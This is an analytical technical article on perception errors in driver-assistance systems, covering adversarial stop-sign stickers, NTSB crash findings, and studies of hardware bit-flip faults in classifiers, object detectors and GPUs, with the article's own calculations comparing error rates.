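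Both studies relied on the display, and a false speed limit does harm only if the car or driver acts on it. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Ford cruise control that can follow posted limits. It takes them from a map and the camera, and uses the camera's reading if the two disagree, so the map would not correct a false sign. But maps can be wrong too. In a work zone where one of the crashes happened, the map still listed 55 mph although the signs showed 45.

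### Missing a sign in one frame and in every frame

A camera that takes 20 frames per second gives a car many chances to see a sign. Let p be the probability of missing it in one frame. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in all of n frames is pⁿ. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector misses the sign either in every frame or in none, the probability is p however large n is. For one second of video (n = 20), the difference is enormous:

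| Missed per frame | Missed in all 20, independent | Missed in all 20, fully correlated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1% |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 50% |
| 71% | 0.1% | 71% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |

Real errors lie between these extremes, and the correlated ones cause most of the cases in which the detector misses every frame. Suppose low sun blinds the camera completely on one drive in a hundred, and on the other drives the detector misses 1% of frames at random. It then misses about 2% of all frames, roughly half of them because of the sun. But the sun causes practically all of the drives on which it misses all 20 frames. A sticker also tends to cause correlated errors because it appears in every frame, although its effect changes with distance.

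### Between the detector and the brakes

Driving systems act on objects tracked over multiple frames rather than on single frames. A tracker starts a track when the detector has found an object in several consecutive frames (four in Baidu Apollo, a widely studied driving system) and deletes it only after a run of misses (six in Apollo). A planner then decides how to respond to the tracked objects, and a controller operates the pedals and steering. In *SoK*'s simulations, stop-sign stickers worked well at close range, but by then the tracker was already tracking the sign, and the car stopped.

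Wang and colleagues measured errors per frame and failures per drive for five combinations of attack and detector. They filmed printed stop signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and calculated how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine distance bands. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph while the simulation randomly deleted detections at the measured rates. The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71.2% over the nine bands. But none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in the settings where it reliably stopped for an unaltered sign.

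Most of that 71.2% is intrinsic error. Averaged in the same way, the detector, YOLO v2, missed the unaltered sign in 66.4% of frames, so the sticker added less than five percentage points. The detector never found either sign beyond 20 metres, and between 10 and 20 metres it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

Distance explains much of the remaining gap between errors per frame and failures per drive. The table gives the percentage of frames in which a newer detector, YOLO v5, missed the sign. The last column is for Wang and colleagues' redesigned version of the attack.

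| Distance | Unaltered sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15–20 m | 0 | 0.3 | 47.2 |
| 20–25 m | 1.3 | 11.8 | 93.4 |
| 25–30 m | 10.6 | 51.6 | 99.7 |
| 30–35 m | 47.7 | 96.1 | 100 |
| Average from 4 to 45 m | 26.0 | 41.0 | 62.3 |

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s) and 6 m/s², which is hard braking, this is about 20 metres. At distances beyond 30 metres, the original sticker hides the sign well, but the detector detects it in 88% of frames between 25 and 20 metres, which leaves the car just enough distance to stop.

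At 20 frames per second, the car's camera captures about six frames in each 5-metre band. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign with the original sticker in all 18 frames between 35 and 20 metres is 0.961⁶ × 0.516⁶ × 0.118⁶, or about 4 in 100 million. With the redesigned sticker, the probability is 0.997⁶ × 0.934⁶, or about 65%, although the average miss rate is only one and a half times as high. The redesigned sticker made the car cross the line in all ten simulated runs at 35 mph, because the tracker ignores an isolated detection.

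The redesign changes only the sign sizes the attacker trains on. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with size s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length. As a car approaches at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/s², so small, distant views are by far the most common. Earlier attacks gave all sizes equal weight. Wang and colleagues used the 1/s² weighting. They also left out distances shorter than the braking distance, where it is too late to stop, and distances at which the detector can hardly detect the sign. Averaged over the detectors and speeds they compared, the car crossed the line in about 70% of runs with both changes, and in less than 30% with either change alone.

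The result of zero failures for the original attacks is less certain than it looks. With ten runs per setting, a true failure rate of up to about 26% could still produce no failures. The program also deleted detections independently, but consecutive frames from a real camera are nearly alike, so misses probably occur in clusters. Apollo's tracker drops the sign after six consecutive misses. At a miss rate of 51.6%, the probability of missing the sign in six given frames is 1.9% if the misses are independent and 51.6% if they are fully correlated.

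The results also depend on how hard the car brakes. At a gentler 3.4 m/s², stopping from 35 mph takes 36 metres. With the original sticker, the car then crossed the line in 20% of runs using Apollo's tracker settings and 50% using those of another system, Autoware. The sticker may not have caused all of these failures, since at that distance YOLO v5 misses even an unaltered sign in about three quarters of frames.

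At least one older attack did succeed at the level of the whole system. In the same simulator, an existing T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors led to collisions with the pedestrian in 47% of runs, and the redesigned version did so in 82%.

False signs must also work from a distance. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs, while the older attacks never did, largely because the detector recognised their patterns only at short range. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tested patterns carried by pedestrians, which cause a detector to report a stop sign when the pedestrians stand close together. In several tests, the model often detected the false sign but the car did not stop, and the researchers could not yet explain why.

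A planner can also limit the damage when the car doesn't see a sign. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that stop signs blow over in the wind and that detectors miss some intact ones, so designers have to make cars safe at junctions without a visible sign. They also have to deal with road signs printed on pedestrians' shirts, which pose much the same problem as a false sign on a poster.

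### Fatal crashes without an attacker

The NTSB report on Ford's BlueCruise system describes two crashes in which nobody had tampered with anything. BlueCruise steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver has to keep watching the road. On 24 February 2024, a Ford using the system in San Antonio, Texas, was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane. Eight days later, another hit a stationary Hyundai in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph and pushed it into a second car. Three people died in the two crashes. According to the vehicles' data, neither the driver nor the system braked before either impact.

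Above 65 mph, Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles, because sensors sometimes mistake signs and bridges for them and sudden, needless braking is dangerous at high speed. The system counts a vehicle as stationary if its sensors have never registered it as moving. It therefore keeps ignoring a car that was already stopped when it came into view, however many frames show it.

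Automatic emergency braking has no such cut-off, but it requires high confidence from the combined camera and radar data. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. A second sensor can reduce or increase misses, depending on how the system combines the two. If a camera and a radar each miss 10% of obstacles independently, a system that brakes when either detects one misses 1%. A system that brakes only when both detect one misses 19%, but has fewer false alarms. Ford's method is more complicated than a vote, but requiring high confidence has a similar effect to requiring both sensors to agree.

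Two seconds before the impact in Philadelphia, the Hyundai was about 64 metres ahead of the Ford. The system's data for that moment list a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and 4.65 metres to the side, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. That vehicle's distance and the calculated time to collision, 7.3 seconds, imply a speed of about 49 mph, so it was probably a car in another lane. Braking at 6 m/s² from two seconds before the impact would have halved the Ford's speed but not prevented the crash.

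The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. The driver in San Antonio was distracted, probably by the navigation system. The driver in Philadelphia was speeding, impaired by alcohol, and probably using a phone. The board listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing cause only in San Antonio. It found that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. A driver is supposed to catch the system's errors, but the driver and the system are not independent safeguards, because people pay less attention to a system that usually works.

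Tracking failed in a different way when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Fortune (2018) reported from the preliminary findings that the vehicle's sensors detected her about six seconds before impact, and that the system classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system could not predict her path because its labels for her kept changing, and it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Here too, the NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause.

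Calculating an error rate from these crashes would require knowing how many stationary vehicles and pedestrians the systems handled correctly. The number of failures is also uncertain, because the NTSB considers the federal data on crashes with partial automation probably incomplete. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash from the investigators a month after it happened.

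## Random bit flips in 30 image classifiers

Rare hardware faults could still be more dangerous than a model's own mistakes if the errors they cause are much worse. Two papers from the University of Iowa measured both kinds of error on the same networks and assessed what each mistake would mean for a self-driving car. Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022) ran the original experiment in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, and Rahman and colleagues extended it in 2024. They report that failures caused by hardware faults are up to four times as likely to be safety-critical as the models' own mistakes. That figure compares the share of each kind of error that is safety-critical, but the models' own mistakes occur far more often.

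### One flipped bit per run

The researchers tested 12 classifiers for ImageNet, 13 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for the traffic signs of GTSRB, all standard networks such as VGG, ResNet and MobileNet. They first ran every model without faults on 10,000 test images per dataset to find its intrinsic errors. They then injected 3,000 faults while the model processed images it had labelled correctly, and another 3,000 while it processed images it had mislabelled.

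To inject a fault, the program picks a layer at random, picks one of the numbers the layer has just computed, and flips one of that number's 32 bits. It finishes the run with the corrupted number and compares the predicted class with that of the fault-free run. If the classes match, the fault was masked. The whole process runs in software on ordinary Intel processors.

Resuming the calculation after the flip is easy in VGG16, where each layer takes its input only from the layer before. Most newer networks have branches, and the existing fault injector for TensorFlow 2, a widely used machine-learning framework, could not propagate an error through them. *TENSORFI+* (Laskar, Rahman and Li, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that can. It first maps which layers feed which. In the paper's example, the network has 13 layers, numbered 0 to 12, and the fault hits layer 6. Layer 9 takes the outputs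 of layers 4 and 6, and layer 10 takes those of layers 8 and 9, so the output of layer 6 alone is not enough to compute the rest. The tool finds the next layer where all branches have rejoined, layer 10, and works backwards to identify the inputs it requires. It computes layer 9 from the corrupted output of layer 6 and the intact output of layer 4, computes layer 8 without any fault, and passes both results to layer 10. The remaining layers form a single chain to the prediction. A run with an injected fault took on average 7.62 times as long as a normal one.

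The experiment simulates a soft error in an intermediate result, which affects only the image being processed. It leaves out flipped bits in stored weights, which would affect every image until the weights were rewritten. It also assumes one flip per run, although *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a fault in a graphics processor can corrupt several output values.

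### Which confusions count as dangerous

Laskar and colleagues put classes in the same group if a car should react to them in the same way, and they placed each group in one of two supergroups. A car that mistakes a bus for a cab will still brake, but it may not if it mistakes the bus for an albatross.

| Supergroup | ImageNet groups |
| --- | --- |
| A | People, two-wheelers, four-wheelers, emergency vehicles, big animals, buildings and landforms |
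| B | Small animals, tools and household objects, birds and aircraft, boats and ships |

A misclassification is safety-critical if the original class is in supergroup A and the new class is not. Mistaking a boy for a car or a flower is therefore safety-critical, while mistaking a boy for a girl counts as harmless. Any misclassification of an object from supergroup B also counts as harmless, including mistaking a flower for a boy, because the car using the classifier would only be overcautious.

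The original class is the true label for an intrinsic error and the fault-free run's prediction, which may itself be wrong, for a hardware-induced error. In one example, a model misclassified a scuba diver as a snorkel without any fault, a dangerous error because it mistakes a person for an object. A fault changed the prediction to "broccoli", but this change counts as harmless because snorkels and broccoli are both in supergroup B.

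The definition fits real driving only loosely. ImageNet's only classes for people are ballplayer, groom and scuba diver, so it has none for pedestrians. Needless braking can also be harmful, and Ford made its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed partly to prevent such braking.

### The shares in the two papers

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images mislabelled without faults | 20–30% | 20–31% |
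| Safety-critical share of these mistakes | 6–8% | about 16% |
| Faults that change the prediction | 1–4% | 1–2% |
| Safety-critical share of these changes | 26% | 37% |
| Ratio of the two shares, as published | 4.1 | 2.3 |

The "up to 4 times" in the headline is the ImageNet ratio. The 16% for CIFAR-100 is calculated from the published ratio of 2.3, while the papers' text gives a share of roughly 20%. For the GTSRB traffic signs, the papers report only accuracy and masking. The five models mislabelled 1.0% to 2.4% of the signs, and about 1% of faults changed their predictions.

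Without faults, the models mostly confused similar classes. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet101 mislabelled 34 pictures of babies, 26 of them as a girl, boy, man or woman. It also mislabelled 11 pictures of apples, all as mushrooms, sweet peppers or pears. Faults caused stranger mistakes. They changed the label of a tank to keyboard, clock, trout or apple, and the label of a timber wolf, which the model had taken for a coyote, to ping-pong ball.

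The average ImageNet model changed its answer in 1.88% of the runs on images it had classified correctly and 1.82% of the runs on images it had misclassified. A small numerical disturbance should change the answer mainly when two classes are nearly tied, which one would expect to happen more often on misclassified images. The similar rates suggest that the faults that change the answer are so large that the model's confidence hardly matters.

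### From shares to rates

A share of errors shows how bad an error is likely to be once it happens. The danger to a passenger also depends on how often errors happen, which can be estimated from the papers' averages. The calculations in this part and the next two are this reference's own.

The average ImageNet model in the study mislabels 25.1% of images. If 7% of these mistakes are safety-critical, the model makes a safety-critical mistake on

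0.251 × 0.07 ≈ 1.75%

of all images, with its hardware working perfectly. A fault changes the prediction in 1.85% of runs on average, and 26% of the changes are safety-critical, which gives

0.0185 × 0.26 ≈ 0.48%

of the runs *that contain a fault*. So even if a fault struck during every single inference, the hardware would cause less than a third as many safety-critical errors as the model. The average error rate would rise from 25.1% to at most 26.5%. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives about 3.8% for the model and again 0.48% for the faults.

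In reality nearly all inferences are free of faults. A camera that delivers 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so

safety-critical errors from faults, per frame = (faults per hour ÷ 108,000) × 0.0048.

The table uses two fault rates. Both are assumptions for illustration and not measurements of any chip. One fault per hour is deliberately extreme.

| Assumed fault rate | Faults per frame | Safety-critical errors from faults, per frame | Safety-critical errors from the model, per frame |
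| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per hour | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0175 |
| 1,000 per billion hours | 9.3 × 10⁻¹² | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0175 |

At one fault per hour, the model causes about 400,000 times as many safety-critical errors as the hardware. At 1,000 faults per billion hours, it causes about 400 billion times as many. The two would cause equal numbers of these errors if the chip had roughly 110 faults per second.

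The last column assumes that images from a car's camera are as hard to classify as ImageNet's, which is doubtful, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large. The comparison may even understate the relative importance of the model's own mistakes, because they tend to persist from one frame to the next, while a soft error of the simulated kind affects only one frame, which a tracker like Apollo's would usually filter out.

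Rahman and colleagues expect the difference between the two sources of error to widen, because models are becoming more accurate while smaller transistors make soft errors more frequent. But both trends would narrow the gap in rates, which is very large. Even the most accurate network in the study, a ResNet34 for traffic signs, mislabels about 1% of its images.

### What an unrelated answer would score

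Suppose that a fault replaced the model's answer with a class drawn at random, without any regard to the image. Only an image whose fault-free prediction is in supergroup A can then produce a safety-critical change, and about 30% of the sampled ImageNet images belong to that supergroup. About a quarter of ImageNet's classes are in A. The random answer would therefore land in B three times out of four, which always counts as safety-critical for an image from A. Otherwise it would land in A, which counts only if the group is different. Depending on how the classes in A are divided into groups, the expected share is between

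0.30 × 0.75 = 22.5% and 0.30 × 1 = 30%.

The measured share is 26%.

The prediction can be more precise for CIFAR-100 because all its classes are equally common and the researchers based their groups on its official categories. Supergroup A contains 40 of the 100 classes: 15 large animals, 10 outdoor objects and landscapes, 8 four-wheelers, 5 kinds of people and 2 two-wheelers. For an image from one of these classes, a random answer falls into the same group about 10% of the time and into a different group about 90% of the time. The expected share is therefore 0.40 × 0.90 = 36%, and the measured share is 37%.

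The 26% and 37% therefore mostly reflect how many test images the researchers classed as safety-critical. With the same networks and faults, a test set with 10% of its images in supergroup A would have produced a share of about 10% or less. The experiment did show that the models' own errors are safety-critical far less often than random answers would be. The headline ratio of 4.1 is roughly the factor by which these two rates differ for the ImageNet models.

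The published examples support this reading, although the predictions after a fault are not evenly spread over the classes. For DenseNet121 on ImageNet, the papers list 58 changed predictions for six kinds of image. In 17 of them, "tench", a freshwater fish, replaced the original prediction, such as a police van, a coyote or a parking meter. Tench is the first class in ImageNet's list, and a program that picks the highest of 1,000 scores may well return the first one if the fault has turned them all into NaN. For the CIFAR-100 network, "clock" and "keyboard" account for 19 of 30 changed predictions. If every fault produced the same prediction from supergroup B, the safety-critical share would equal the share of images in A.

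About 25% of the images in the full ImageNet test set are in supergroup A, and a random sample of 10,000 should match that to within about one percentage point. The papers give about 30% for their sample, and rounding may explain part of the difference. With 25% of images in A, random answers would be safety-critical in 19% to 25% of cases, a little below the measured share.

### How few changes each share rests on

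Each model received 6,000 injected faults, but nearly all of them were masked. ResNet50 on ImageNet masked 98.33% of the 3,000 faults on correctly labelled images, which leaves 50 changed predictions. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of changes is 1.3% to 2.2%. If 13 of the 50 changes (26%) were safety-critical, the interval for that share would be 16% to 40%. The intrinsic shares are much more precise because each is based on about 2,500 mistakes per model.

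Of 3,000 injected faults, 13 caused safety-critical errors, which gives an interval of 0.25% to 0.74% for the rate of such errors per fault. The whole interval is well below the model's own rate of 1.75%, so the conclusion about rates holds despite the small sample. The average over all models is also fairly reliable, because the 12 ImageNet networks together produced about 1,330 changed predictions, enough to put the average share between roughly 24% and 28%.

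Comparisons between networks are less certain. The safety-critical share on correctly labelled ImageNet images ranges from 10% to 38% across the 12 models, but chance alone could produce most of that spread. MobileNetV2 had only 19 changed predictions, so each one moves its share by about five percentage points. The rate of changed predictions is also unstable. In their paper on TensorFI+, Laskar and colleagues injected another 3,000 faults into each of the 30 networks. MobileNet changed its answer in 0.93% of those runs, compared with 1.77% on correctly labelled images and 1.23% on mislabelled ones in the main experiment.

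*DeepVigor+* (2024) is too pessimistic about estimating a single share when it describes fault injection on modern networks as prohibitively slow at an acceptable level of confidence. Estimating ResNet50's safety-critical share to within two percentage points would take about 110,000 injections. At 0.145 seconds per injected run on the researchers' 28-core machine, that would take about four and a half hours. Reaching the same precision separately for each of ResNet50's 176 layers would take over a month.

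### Other ways of grouping the classes

People can disagree about which confusions are dangerous, so Rahman and colleagues repeated the ImageNet analysis with two other groupings. One merges emergency vehicles, two-wheelers and four-wheelers. The other splits the animals into smaller groups and moves weapons from supergroup B to A. The table gives the range of safety-critical shares across the models.

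| Grouping | Mistakes without faults | Faults on correctly labelled images | Faults on mislabelled images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 6–8% | 10–37% | 14–37% |
| All road vehicles together | 5–7% | 5–40% | 13–37% |
| Smaller groups, weapons in A | 8–10% | 21–40% | 21–43% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that faults produce a higher safety-critical share no matter how the groups are formed. This is true of the averages but not of every model. When all road vehicles are grouped together, the lowest share under faults is 5%, which is no higher than the shares without faults.

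A stable result is expected if the answers after a fault have little to do with the image. Merging three vehicle groups changes the outcome only when a random answer is another kind of vehicle, which is rare. Moving weapons into supergroup A raises the shares in all three columns because more images can then produce a safety-critical error. The regrouping shows that the result did not come from a lucky choice of categories, but the most important feature is the same in all three groupings. Supergroup B holds most of the classes, and errors on its images never count as safety-critical.

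### The sensitive bits

To find the sensitive bits, Rahman and colleagues injected 1,000 faults into each of the 32 bit positions of four networks: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50 and Xception. Bit 0 is the last fraction bit, and bit 31 is the sign. On ImageNet, the sensitive positions were bits 26 to 30, plus bit 25 in VGG19. On CIFAR-100, they were bits 24 to 30, and bit 30 was the most sensitive.

These are all exponent bits. Flipping bit 24 multiplies or divides a number by 4, bit 25 by 16 and bit 26 by 256. The ImageNet networks thus mostly tolerated errors of up to a factor of 16 in a single value, but often not errors of a factor of 256 or more.

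A random flip hits one of the five positions from 26 to 30 in about 16% of runs. Since only 1.85% of all faults change the prediction, at least seven out of eight flips in those positions must be harmless on average. The value before the flip explains much of this. Take bit 27, which changes a number by a factor of 65,536:

| Value before the flip | Value after flipping bit 27 | Value after flipping bit 30 |
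| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 196,608 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000076 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 0 | almost 0 | 2 |

Flipping bit 27 makes an activation of 3 enormous and shrinks an activation of 0.5 to almost zero, while flipping bit 30 does the reverse. Zeros, which are common after ReLU, change little in either case. *TreeFI* (2026) confirms the effect in one layer of a small network, ResNet8, where accuracy after a flip depended strongly on the original value. It used 65,536 injections for each of the two bits. Experiments that choose faults at random regardless of the values, as the Iowa study does, therefore average over very different cases.

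The same ranking of bits appears in other kinds of network. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) reports that the most significant bits do disproportionate damage in quantised classifiers, which compute with low-precision numbers. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026), which covers language models and image generators, found that the type of bit mattered more than the number of faults. With 1% of the stored numbers corrupted, errors in the lowest fraction bits left the output's signal-to-noise ratio near 27 decibels, while errors in the sign and exponent bits reduced it to below 10 decibels.

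### Early layers, late layers and pooling

Rahman and colleagues also injected 1,000 faults into each layer of the same four networks. Safety-critical errors were most likely in the first layers, became rarer towards the middle and increased again in the last few. They reason that an early error can spread through more layers, and that the last layers are usually fully connected, so one wrong value reaches every output at once. Max-pooling layers were more sensitive than the convolutional layers around them, probably partly because max pooling keeps only the largest of several activations, so its outputs are less often zero.

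The 2025 review by Li and colleagues found a different pattern in older networks. In AlexNet and CaffeNet, faults in deeper layers were more likely to change the prediction, while in NiN the chance was about the same in every layer. AlexNet and CaffeNet use a type of normalisation that divides each value by an amount that grows with the neighbouring values, which shrinks an outlier before it can spread. NiN and the VGG networks have no such layers, and ResNet50 and Xception normalise with factors fixed during training, which don't adapt to an outlier. The lack of adaptive normalisation may be why early faults did more harm in the Iowa experiments.

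The details of the layer profiles are not very reliable because they are based on small counts. At the average rates, 1,000 faults in a layer change about 20 predictions, and about 5 of those changes are safety-critical. A count of 5 is compatible with a true average anywhere from 2 to 12.

The averages over layers don't describe a real chip either, because TensorFI+ picks each layer with equal probability regardless of its size. VGG16's first convolutional layer computes 3.2 million values per image and its last layer computes 1,000, so each of the final scores is about 3,200 times as likely to receive a fault as each value in the first layer. On a real chip, particles are more likely to corrupt a layer that occupies more of the hardware for longer. Weighting layers by that likelihood would change the 1% to 4% rates of changed predictions, but nobody can tell from these data whether they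 would rise or fall.

### The case for protecting the hardware anyway

Apart from the ratio, Rahman and colleagues' first argument is that a model's ordinary mistakes are easier to test for than soft errors. Anyone can run a mislabelled image through the model again, get the same mistake, and check whether a new version has fixed it. A soft error leaves no trace, and the same image will almost certainly get its usual label on the next run. Engineers can therefore study the mistakes a model tends to make before a car goes on the road and design the rest of the system around them, which they cannot do for an answer unrelated to the image. The argument is sound but limited, because reproducible mistakes are not necessarily easy to remove, as the obvious errors of the best ImageNet classifiers show.

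The data support their second point, that a typical hardware-induced error is worse. Given one randomly chosen error of each kind and the ability to remove only one, a manufacturer should remove the hardware-induced error. In practice, manufacturers choose between spending on better models and spending on better hardware, so the number of errors of each kind also matters.

The third point is the strongest for carmakers, because the 10 FIT limit on soft errors applies regardless of the network's accuracy. The average ImageNet model would reach that limit at about 540 faults per billion hours if every changed prediction counted as a failure, or at about 2,100 if only safety-critical changes counted. Without protection, the single memory buffer from the accelerator study by Li and colleagues would have about 125 bit flips in a billion hours. A chip can therefore exceed the limit even though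 its faults barely increase the total number of wrong labels.

Rahman and colleagues cite protection techniques that slow a network down by up to 48% even when no fault occurs, which would be hard to justify if a larger, more accurate model could run in the same time. Much faster methods exist because most harmful flips make a number enormous. Li and colleagues record the normal range of values in each layer, add a 10% margin, and raise an alarm when an activation falls outside it. In their tests, this caught 92.5% of the faults that would have changed the prediction. A later version, Ranger, forces such values back into the normal range without repeating the calculation. Across eight networks, it reduced harmful outcomes by a factor of 3 to 50, with no loss of accuracy and a negligible slowdown.

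## Two checks on the bit-flip result: object detectors and simulated GPU circuits

The University of Iowa experiments flipped one random bit per run in networks that give each image a single label. A car needs a network that finds several objects at once, and a fault in a real chip may corrupt far more than one bit. Later studies of object detectors, simulated circuits and chips in particle beams test how much these differences matter.

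### One flipped bit in an object detector

In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) injected random bit flips into three object detectors. YOLOv3 and RetinaNet predict all their boxes in one pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. The test images came from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and from KITTI and Lyft, two datasets recorded from cars. For each image, a program flipped one bit of a 32-bit activation or weight in the convolutional layers and restored it afterwards.

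A detector's answer can be partly wrong, so the researchers had to define what counts as a changed answer. They call an image silently corrupted if the fault changes its number of false objects or its number of missed objects. Their measure, IVMOD (image-wise vulnerability metric for object detection), is

IVMOD_SDC = silently corrupted images ÷ images processed with a fault.

This rate leaves out images for which the calculation produced a NaN or an infinity, because software can check for those values. A companion rate, IVMOD_DUE, covers those images. To count false and missed objects, a program pairs the predicted boxes with the true objects to get the best overall match. A pair is valid only if the classes agree and the two boxes share at least half of the total area they cover together. The matching does not use the detector's confidence in a box.

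Flips in activations silently corrupted 0.4% to 1.8% of images, and flips in weights 1.5% to 4.2%. These frequencies are similar to those for the Iowa classifiers, which changed their label after 1% to 4% of faults. One extra box is enough to count as corruption here, but the damage was often much larger, as these averages show.

| Detector and images | False objects added (activation flips) | True objects lost (activation flips) | False objects added (weight flips) | True objects lost (weight flips) |
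| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 333 | 42.2% | 198 | 23.3% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36 | 41.3% | 59 | 21.7% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 | 46.6% | 145 | 21.3% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 33 | 16.1% | 7 | 4.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0 | 25.3% | 0 | 9.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0 | 33.3% | 0 | 29.6% |

When flips hit the most damaging bit positions, some detectors lost about 90% of the objects they had found without the fault. The number of false boxes in an image reached 1,000, the most the program allowed. The count alone can mislead because it doesn't include how much of the image the false objects cover. The 36 false objects on KITTI covered 62.5% of the image on average, while the 333 on COCO covered only 36.8%, so a planner looking for free road would have more trouble with the KITTI errors.

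Almost all the damage from weight flips came from flips in the top exponent bit. A random flip hits that bit one time in 32 (3.1%), so the corruption rates for weights largely reflect how often this happens.

As with classifiers, then, few faults affect a detector's output, but those that do can change it drastically. Even at one activation fault per hour, with 1.8% of faults corrupting an image, faults would spoil about one frame every 56 hours, far less often than the detectors miss objects without any fault.

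### Why average precision misstates the hazard

The usual score for a detector is average precision. For each class, a program ranks the predicted boxes from all images by confidence and works down the list. At each step it calculates the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve these pairs form, averaged over the classes.

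Suppose a test set has 1,000 images with one car each, and the detector finds 900 of the cars and makes no false detections. Its average precision is 90%. A fault then adds 1,000 false cars to one of the images, which makes that image unusable whatever their confidence. If the false cars all have full confidence, they rank first, so precision never rises above 900/1,900, or 47%, and average precision drops to 43%. If they all have the lowest confidence, they rank last and average precision stays at 90%.

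Both distortions appear in Qutub and colleagues' data. Weight flips lowered YOLOv3's average precision on KITTI from 89.4% to 34.4%, although the detections changed in only a few per cent of the images. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, activation flips changed average precision by less than 0.1 points. Yet in 0.7% of the images, the flips removed an average of a third of the detected objects.

### Faults that last longer than a frame

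A tracker such as Apollo's would usually discard an error that lasts for one frame. Qutub and colleagues therefore also simulated permanent faults, in which a bit always reads 1 whatever value the program writes to it. They ran YOLOv3 on a 126-frame Lyft video with 1,000 such faults in weights and another 1,000 in activations. A simple tracker accepted a false object if it appeared in at least 10 of 15 successive frames (half a second of video).

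After correcting for the bits they had skipped as harmless, they found that 3% of weight faults and 1.8% of activation faults produced false objects that lasted this long. A fault in the top exponent bit of a weight did so 96% of the time, and the false objects then covered more than 81% of the image on average. That bit is one of 32, and 96% of 1/32 is 3.0%, so it accounts for nearly all of the 3%. Lasting misses of real objects were much rarer.

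Tracking does not protect against these faults. But a simple check could catch an obstacle that suddenly fills four fifths of the view and stays there, because that is so implausible. An object that the detector keeps missing would be harder to notice.

### Newer results on driving networks

*Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception* (Munir, 2026), a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino, tested YOLOP, a network that finds vehicles, drivable road and lane lines in a single pass. In the main experiments, Munir added random noise to the weights in five spatial patterns, with 385 runs per pattern on each of five driving videos. A run failed if any of 11 measures crossed a threshold, for example if the lane lines overlapped with those of the fault-free run by less than 90%.

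| Pattern | Weights affected | Failed runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single point | One weight | 3.3% |
| Row | A stretch of one filter | 1.9% |
| Column | The same position in several filters | 0.7% |
| Bullet wake | A sparse diagonal trail | 9.9% |
| Shattered glass | A dense cluster of rows and columns | 10.5% |

The totals for the larger patterns must be too low. Under shattered glass, the lane-line overlap alone missed its threshold in 14.0% of runs, so the share of runs with any failure must be at least that high. The ranking of the two worst patterns is therefore uncertain, but both clearly did more harm than a single wrong weight.

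Lane lines suffered most in these tests, but the detector's confidence never fell far enough to count as a failure. The results look much milder than Qutub and colleagues', probably because the type of fault was different. Munir scaled the noise to the normal spread of the weights, so no weight became extremely large. The experiments therefore show the effect of moderately wrong weights rather than that of a flipped exponent bit.

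Neither study included a moving car. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, connected the driver-assistance system OpenPilot to a driving simulator and flipped bits in its network while the car followed another vehicle. They mainly studied carefully selected flips, but also tried two random ones per drive. With the random flips, the car came too close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5% of the one-minute drives, compared with none without faults. It left its lane in 1% of drives with or without the flips, and never crashed. These results are only partly reassuring, because the random flips affected only sign bits, not the exponent bits that do most of the damage.

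### What a defect in a GPU does to the results

All the bit-flip experiments so far assume that researchers know what a fault looks like by the time it reaches the software. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by simulating the individual logic gates of a production-class data-centre GPU, the type of chip that runs most large neural networks. For each test, the researchers fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, as a manufacturing defect or wear might do, and ran one of 63 small programs that add numbers, multiply numbers or multiply matrices. They compared the output memory with that of a fault-free run.

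The campaign took more than three million simulator hours. It produced about 25,000 cases of silent data corruption, plus 28,000 in which the program hung or the chip reported an error. The silent cases contained some 600 million wrong values.

| Type of wrong value | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Not-a-number (NaN) | 0.39% |
| Plus or minus infinity | 0.62% |
| Zero instead of the result | 50.68% |
| Other flipped bits | 48.31% |

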